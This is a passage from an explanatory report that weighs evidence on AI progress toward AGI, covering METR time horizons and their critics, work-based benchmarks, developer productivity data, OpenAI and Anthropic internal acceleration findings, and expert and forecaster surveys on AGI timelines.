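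To test whether the flexible curve was an improvement, the two statisticians divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their statistical models did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new horizon lies outside METR's original 95% confidence interval. The horizons of recent AI models, which are well above the flat stretch, are less affected.

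Despite this result, Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's straight-line horizons. METR's chart is therefore a good picture of how ability at these tasks has grown, but the conversion to minutes is doubtful, especially for the models of 2023 and 2024.

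In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps that represent equal gains in capability, because each one measures something related to capability and not capability itself. This objection applies to both Epoch's index and METR's horizons. It is strongest against claims about the exact shape of the growth. It is much weaker against the claim that models have improved, because a model that completes nearly everything its predecessor could, and many longer tasks, is better at those tasks on any scale.

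### METR's update of November 2026

By autumn 2026 the tasks in the old suite were too short for the best models, and almost none required judgement. METR responded to both problems on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for publicly available models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, the new suite, TH2, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite.

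Capabilities continued to grow exponentially on tasks that a computer can check. The combined doubling time reported for the update is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. The doubling time is longer than the 89 days in METR's January table and slightly shorter than the four months usually quoted for the original chart.

The accuracy of a doubling time that includes very long tasks depends on how well METR knows their length. Timing several engineers on a task that lasts weeks would be extremely expensive, and Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates. Suppose the estimates for the longest tasks are twice too high, while those for shorter tasks are right. A measured tenfold rise over one year would then really be fivefold, and the doubling time would be 5.2 months instead of 3.6. Growth would still be fast, but extending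 it for three years would give a horizon one-eighth as long.

A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had also warned that difficulty may not keep rising evenly with task length beyond 30 hours. It could level off again, so that horizons rise sharply with little gain in ability, or it could climb steeply, so that progress appears to stall. They argue that checks based on the straight-line formula would not reveal either.

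The open-ended tasks are not scored by a program. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks are closer to the parts of research that are hard to train with reinforcement learning, such as choosing a direction that may not produce results for months.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluation designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These results could be consistent if the bar is a standard of competent work and usefulness requires more, such as a design that METR would actually run. But Newsroom America does not define the bar, so the results are best reported together. Reporting only the first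 would leave out a year of improvement, while reporting only the second would suggest a success that METR's staff did not see.

In either case, the designs fall short of the models' results on checkable tasks, but this does not show that judgement is improving more slowly. Moving from clearly below a standard to borderline above it in a year could be a large or small gain, and a rating in words can't be compared with a time horizon that doubles every few months. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

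### What software tasks show about general competence

The horizon series is good evidence that AI has improved in one important area, software. Long software tasks require a model to understand instructions, plan, keep track of what it has done and recover from errors. Other computer work requires these abilities too, but it is unclear how much of the improvement transfers to it.

METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin quotes several of the differences from the original paper. A program can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work or value judgements. No task involves other agents, few require the model to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few have severe consequences for a mistake. In most of the tasks, an agent can try again after a mistake, unlike an engineer who has deleted a customer's database. Witkin concludes that the benchmark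 shows "almost nothing" about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That goes too far, since a model that could not complete these tidy tasks would be very unlikely to manage messier ones. But it is a fair warning against assuming that a model with a long time horizon can do a whole job.

Longer horizons make this problem worse. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) observes that its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve collaboration. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. None of METR's tasks included several rounds of interaction with a person, so the data do not show which.

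It is also uncertain whether a time horizon makes sense for work other than software. The measure works only if the time a task takes a person predicts how difficult it is for AI. Human time predicts this well for software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite two cases where it does not. METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and Mertens and colleagues (2026) found that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If a model can write a report that would take a person a week but cannot reliably arrange a meeting, which would take a person ten minutes, an employer could learn very little about either task from a single time horizon for office work.

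The growth rate may be specific to software as well. Epoch AI compared several measures and found that progress had accelerated on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models and could have missed a change. Even within AI research, success rates are lower on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents complete 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do inside companies.

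Like Epoch's index, the horizon scale has no point that corresponds to AGI. METR's note mentions an argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, because a system that could do whatever people do would not fail at a task just because it was long. Horizons would then have to grow faster than exponentially at some stage, since steady doubling never reaches infinity. A forecaster who instead extends the current trend has to pick a finite length, such as a month or a year, as the threshold for AGI.

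## AI at paid work: tests and workplace records

Evidence for AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it would have to show AI systems doing most kinds of paid work without help, and doing it better than the people who do it now. METR's time horizons fall short because they are based mainly on software tasks that a program can mark. Researchers have come closer by building tests from work that somebody was paid to do, and by studying what happens when people use AI in their jobs.

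Tests can compare AI with a human expert on the same task under similar conditions, but they leave out most of the task's workplace context. Workplace records include that context, but workers choose which tasks to give the AI and often help it finish them.

### Tests made from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and mechanical engineering, in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and each results in a product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other professionals in the same occupation then judge whether the model's product is better than, worse than or as good as a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

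In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These scores are good evidence of breadth, because the tasks come from dozens of occupations and people in those occupations judged the results. But "won or tied" is a weaker standard than the Charter's "outperform", because a model whose work was always equal to the expert's would score 100%.

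GDPval also covers only work that a person can do at a computer. It includes writing a nurse's care plan, for example, but not caring for the patient. Each task comes with instructions and the necessary files, and the model gets one attempt. Lee points out that in real workplaces, tasks are connected to other tasks, goals can change during a project, and it may be unclear what needs doing. An employer who replaced a lawyer with a model that wins or ties 83% of the time would still need somebody to find the 17% of its work that was worse than an expert's.

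The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects. The projects include architecture, game development, animation and data analysis, and most come from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and the average was nearly 29 hours. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. Manus, the best of the late-2025 agents in the original study, passed on 2.5% of the projects.

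The two tests appeared about a month apart, so progress in AI can't explain the difference between 47.6% and 2.5%. The freelance projects are longer, and many require video, sound or three-dimensional models, which language models handle less well than text. One corrupted file or missing drawing can also make a whole project unacceptable. Neither percentage measures the share of the economy that AI can automate, because each depends on which jobs the designers chose. The results do show that in 2025 a model could match experts on many written products while failing almost all of the larger freelance projects.

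Scoring rules can matter as much as the choice of jobs. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of agents that operate a computer, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% under a rule that counts only fully completed tasks, while GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% under a rule that gives partial credit. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks of five stages each, and completes all five stages of two tasks and three stages of each of the others. It has completed 20% of the tasks but 68% of the stages (34 of 50). A single agent could therefore get two scores almost as far apart as those of Opus 4.8 and Astra.

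The published figures do not show which model did better. An agent that fully completes 20.6% of the tasks could earn almost any partial-credit score from 20.6% upwards, and one with 72.6% partial credit could have fully completed anywhere from none of the tasks to nearly three-quarters of them. Full completion is the more useful measure for an employer who wants an agent to work unsupervised, since an unsubmitted form may be worth nothing. Partial credit is more informative about an assistant, because a worker can often finish what it started. Readers need to check how other work-based tests, such as Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench, are scored before comparing their results with those from OSWorld 2.0.

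### What software developers produce with AI

Software development leaves unusually detailed records because developers store each code change with its date and author. He and colleagues (July 2026) followed 802 developers and found that their pull requests reached 2.09 times the baseline. A pull request is a proposed change that other developers can review before adding it to the product. The increase is a large change in how developers work, but it does not necessarily mean that they add more to the product, because an agent can split one change into three requests and some requests may never be accepted.

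Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase in activity, the amount of coding activity per release more than doubled.

Some of the extra code may belong to projects that developers never finished, and some releases may have contained more than before. Review, testing and decisions about what to build may also have delayed releases, since faster coding does little to speed up that work. In any of these cases, a firm that judged AI by the amount of code would greatly overestimate the gain to its customers.

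These studies provide less evidence about labour substitution than about productivity. A team that releases 30% more software with the same staff could instead release the same amount with about 77% of the staff. Employers might do either, or they might lower their prices and sell more. Counts of code and releases don't show which they chose.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much research such an increase implies, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher (Kwa, 2026). His conclusion assumes that a line of new code is as good as a line of old code, and that the new code is no more verbose.

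One standard economic model shows how the size of the gain depends on the importance of coding:

U = mˢ

- U is the factor by which research output rises.
- m is the factor by which useful code rises.
- s is the share of coding in research, between 0 and 1.

Eight times as much code gives 2.8 times the research output if coding makes up half of research, but only 1.5 times if it makes up a fifth. If half of the new code is padding, these figures fall to 2 and 1.3. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the quality of the code and the role of coding in research, which can't be measured by counting merged code. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree. He also says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

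### Success rates inside OpenAI

Companies that build AI have also begun to publish how often agents succeed at tasks set by the companies' own staff. These tasks are real work, and nobody chose them because they were easy to grade. In September 2026, OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine the tasks its researchers had given coding agents. The classifier sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents failed more often at those tasks, the published success rates are too high.

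OpenAI released an update on 18 November with more detail and a revised method. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of agents working on their own rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Researchers may have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would exaggerate the improvement, or they may have started giving harder tasks to better agents, which would hide some of it.

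Results varied widely by kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update.

| Task | Success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
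| Writing code for systems that run and serve models | 25% |

Two of the lowest success rates are for building software, which is often described as AI's strongest field. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. So even within one company, a single success rate hides the jagged profile that appears in human ability tests.

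The data on human help matter more for the Charter's definition, which requires autonomy. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI nevertheless said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. This definition does not require the system to choose what to study or notice that a question was badly framed.

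OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. According to Infobae, researchers in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. These recollections come from a small group, and people are poor at remembering who first thought of something, but the answers are consistent with the low share of planning in the usage data.

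### Heavy use and what it is worth

By October, the median OpenAI researcher was responsible for $2,400 worth of agent use a day at customer prices, up from $1,500 in September. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each accounted for at least $23,000 a day. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, up from 0.5 in May.

An hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of human work, because agents can spend hours on an approach that fails, and several can work on versions of the same problem. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* made this point about an earlier figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday. OpenAI had not shown that research output rose in proportion. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power, so agents may not have caused all of the increase.

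Agents are not necessarily cheap. The $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices. Testing whether AI meets an economic definition that requires it to replace workers at a profit would take cost figures like this one as well as a success rate.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer who had a model from 2024. These polls are some of the most direct evidence on whether AI can replace workers, because respondents compared AI with a colleague. But the choices were hypothetical, and the respondents work for a company that sells the product and know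 how to use it better than almost anyone, so we cannot use their answers to estimate how many engineers an insurance company could do without.

### Naam's case against benchmark horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from these records that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He uses OpenAI's data and a similar chart that Google published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Google's chart covers only one period, so it cannot show growth.

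From these he estimates that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools. For comparison, he converts the companies' models' scores on Epoch's capability index into METR horizons, using a rule of thumb that about five points on the index double the 80% horizon. The converted horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as his first estimates.

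Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks' bias towards tasks that a program can score. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania uses the same chart to argue against predicting very rapid change from benchmark trends.

Some of the gap comes from a difference in whose working time is counted. METR's times are those of generally skilled programmers. Naam acknowledges, as METR and the forecasters who use its chart had already said, that an expert who knows the project may need only a tenth of that time. If OpenAI's and Google's time estimates refer to such experts, the difference could account for a factor of up to ten, which would leave the benchmark horizons about three or four times too long instead of 33 or 41 times.

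The comparison also uses predicted horizons where METR has no measurements. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times as long as his 16 minutes. If the rule of thumb does not hold for newer models, part of the 33-fold gap is a conversion error rather than a difference between benchmarks and real work.

Even after these corrections, a substantial gap probably remains. Agents that failed more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks in October are clearly not doing whole days of research reliably, whatever their benchmark results.

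### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also claims that real horizons are growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend. This matters more for forecasts than the current gap, because fast exponential growth would soon close even a large one. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at one doubling every four months.

The answer depends heavily on the success rate chosen. OpenAI's published rates for shorter and longer tasks allow a rough calculation with METR's type of curve, taking the middle of the two groups as about three and six hours.

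| Calculated horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | About 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

The real horizon at OpenAI has grown only a little more slowly than METR's at 50% success, but it has hardly grown at 80%, the level Naam uses. The curve flattened over these months because agents improved most on the longest tasks. At the slower rate, five doublings would take about eight years instead of 20 months.

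Neither row can settle the dispute. The 80% figures are far shorter than the tasks they were estimated from, so a small error in the slope changes them greatly. Both rows could also be wrong if researchers changed what they delegated. Still, the pattern makes practical sense, because an agent can get better at hard programming while still failing at short tasks for reasons that have little to do with skill, such as an unclear request or a missing password. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, but employers still have to deal with them.

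His claim that benchmarks overstate reliable, unaided work is therefore well supported. The claim that real ability is improving much more slowly holds at high reliability but may not hold at 50% reliability. Both claims also concern AI research at companies that build AI. Staff there have the newest models and plenty of computing power, so agents could do worse in an ordinary office, though they could do better if the work there is simpler.

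### METR's access to Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and it published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic provided data on training and computing power, benchmark results for unreleased models, internal surveys and records of code. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies it has worked with have given it access to models and free use of them.

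METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the models' scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

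The unreleased models affect this estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. An earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that growth then continued at the old rate.

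Like Epoch's index, Anthropic's is biased towards easily checked tasks, so it may overstate the acceleration. METR also thinks Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make the later rate look more impressive. But METR saw signs that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller change there. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the company's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch's index, only 17% more than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the whole frontier since late 2024. The indexes and periods differ, but a doubling at one company need not mean that the frontier is advancing twice as fast. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with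 the leaders.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR attributes most of this acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty. If the pace rose from one unit a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 units of the increase, and the pace without it would have been 1.2 units a year. METR is confident that Anthropic did not get the acceleration by increasing training compute more quickly, but thinks causes other than AI use probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

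A company can also move faster by hiring more people, buying more data or running more experiments. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration, but they left open how much came from AI. Ruling out faster growth in training compute excludes only one of these explanations, so the 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9 figure.

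In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. If everyone at Anthropic really did 12 times as much useful work, one would expect a much larger effect than a doubling, unless something else, such as chip supply, held the company back.

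People also find it hard to estimate how long work would have taken without a tool they use all day. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey. It cited the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and earlier research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous contributions, though there were some signs that this would soon change. The assessment is therefore evidence of faster growth in one company's models and of AI as a powerful aid to skilled researchers. It does not show AI replacing them, and it covers too narrow a kind of work to be much evidence of the breadth of AI's abilities.

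METR saw no evidence of a shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would prevent further progress within the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more information.

### What Anthropic removed from the report

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which findings depended on missing material. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret the full evidence, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

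Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This is a plausible reason to withhold training methods, but a less convincing one for withholding summary figures on staff, spending and experiments, which would help outsiders separate AI's contribution from that of other inputs.

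The access still had some value as a check on the company. KSL reported that METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

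## What experts and forecasters are asked, and what they answer

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive come either from polls or from models that extrapolate a measured trend. The longest series of polls is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes its 2023 survey. The next survey took place in December 2024 but appeared only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a standing panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments). Anyone can enter a forecast on the website Metaculus.

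Two other polls asked whether present methods are enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, included one in its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. The news site Cybernews ran the other, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) summarises.

| Poll and sample | Date | Event or question | Answer |
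|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 1,714 researchers | October 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 774 researchers | October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers in all | December 2024 | The same two events | 2042 and 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial system beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 2050 |
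| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | Same | 80% chance; if so, 2047 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | 26 July 2026 | One "weakly general" system passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | 26 July 2026 | The "first general AI system" passes four harder tests | October 2032 |
| AAAI, 475 respondents | Published March 2025 | Will scaling up current approaches yield AGI? | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely |
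| Cybernews, 103 researchers | 1 to 9 October 2026 | Does a system exist that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones? | 22.3% say yes |

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts calls the first event in the table "high-level machine intelligence" and the second "full automation of labour". An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close together, but they were more than 60 years apart in 2016 and 2022, 69 years apart in 2023, and 56 years apart in 2024.

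Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for machines that can do every task. One possible reason is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about surgery may well give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

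Adoption does not explain the gap, because the instructions for both questions were "Think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nevertheless says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability.

The format of the question also affects the answers. Half the respondents estimated the probability of high-level machine intelligence within a given number of years, such as 20, and the other half estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, in 2057, and the second group's put it 17 years away, in 2040. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves from both groups. The average curve crosses 50% in 2047, a date that depends on how many people answered in each format.

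Researchers in the same survey also said how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they began working in it. Extending the implied rates of progress gave a third estimate, a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations.

### A date that applies only if AGI arrives

The Forecasting Research Institute specifies its event in much more detail. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A footnote in the same post instead defines the event as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which requires a higher level of skill but sets no limit on cost.

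Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected, supposing that this happens. The median year of 2050 therefore leaves out the possibility that it does not happen this century. Putting it back in requires a multiplication:

P(by year t) = P(before 2100) × P(by year t, if before 2100)

The experts' median answer for the first term on the right is 80%. For the second, they gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

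| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The conditional figure is halfway between those for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median would be about 2057 or 2058.

This is an approximation, because it multiplies medians that may come from different people. An expert who gives 95% and 2035 and another who gives 40% and 2080 both contribute to the published figures, but the second expert's 40% is too low to give an unconditional median date this century. A proper unconditional median would require combining each panelist's own probability and dates, and then taking the median across the panel.

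The event is also a verdict by the panel, so forecasters must predict both the technology and how their colleagues will judge it. An earlier question from the institute asked what share of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030, and the institute's report presented the answers as probabilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that these are different quantities. Someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid progress" may be certain that rapid progress will not happen. The institute corrected the wording, and the objection does not apply to the 2026 question, which asks for a probability.

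### Tests as a definition

Metaculus uses specified tests, rather than a vote, to decide when its AGI questions are resolved. For the "weakly general" question, a single system must pass a fairly easy Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to distinguish it from a person), work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The "first general" question requires passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and sound, scoring highly in every subject of a question set, solving interview-level programming problems, and assembling a model car from instructions.

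These criteria make the questions easier to settle, but a system could meet them and still be unable to do an accountant's job. A system that could do the job might also fail the criteria, because the model car task requires a robot, while the Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work. Part of the gap between 2032 and 2050 must come from the questions describing different events. The rest may come from differences between the groups who answered, but separating the two effects would require asking both groups both questions. The later Metaculus date had moved little by early September, when a reader commenting on a post by the AI Futures Project (2026) gave it as February 2033.

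### Whether present methods are enough

The AAAI question was about whether current approaches would lead to AGI, not when AGI will arrive, though the result is often quoted as evidence that AGI is far away. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. A respondent in early 2025 might have had in mind larger models trained on more text, without the long reasoning, tools and reinforcement learning that developers now use routinely.

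In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of respondents said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said present methods are sufficient and 26.2% said they might be. In the same poll, 66% said AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. Because 52.4% and 66% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of respondents must have given both answers. These respondents either expect the breakthrough and AGI within five years or think the breakthrough has already happened.

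The two surveys used different wording and samples, so the fall from 76% to 52.4% does not measure a change of opinion. The Cybernews survey also had only 103 respondents, so chance alone could move its percentages by eight to ten points either way.

### How a trend becomes a date

Polls and trend-based forecasts can give very different answers to the same question. Poll respondents each decide how to weigh the evidence, whereas a trend-based forecast states its inputs and assumptions so that others can change them and recalculate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. When the survey opened, the longest tasks at which a model had reached 80% success took an expert 1.5 hours. If that length doubles every four months, it would reach eight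 hours about ten months later, in early 2027.

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The project's model first predicts an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that the original version used METR's time horizons to set how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) this would take. The model then projects how fast a company will accumulate effective compute, including the speedup from automating research.

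A simplified calculation leaves out the compute and extends the horizon directly:

T = d × log₂(H* ÷ H₀)

- T is the time until the milestone.
- d is the doubling time.
- H₀ is the present horizon. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes.
- H* is the horizon that counts as reaching the milestone.
- log₂ gives the number of doublings between the two horizons.

If H* is one working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double 9.3 times. At four months per doubling, that takes 37 months, until mid-2029. If H* is three working years, the date is early 2030. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one working year in mid-2028.

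In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because the forecasters shortened the horizon's doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months and cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. The new doubling time came from data, but the new required horizon was a judgement about what a horizon means. By August, Lifland and colleagues said the method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about whether doublings will get shorter.

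They now prefer to start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The model extrapolates uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means no help. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and an Automated Coder would make them 9 times as fast, this quantity has to grow from 0.5 to 8, which is four doublings. Uplift is closer to the milestone than success on a test is, but it is harder to measure directly.

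### The forecast of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic changed these forecasts more than any other evidence. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from these estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments and ideas to pursue.

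| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
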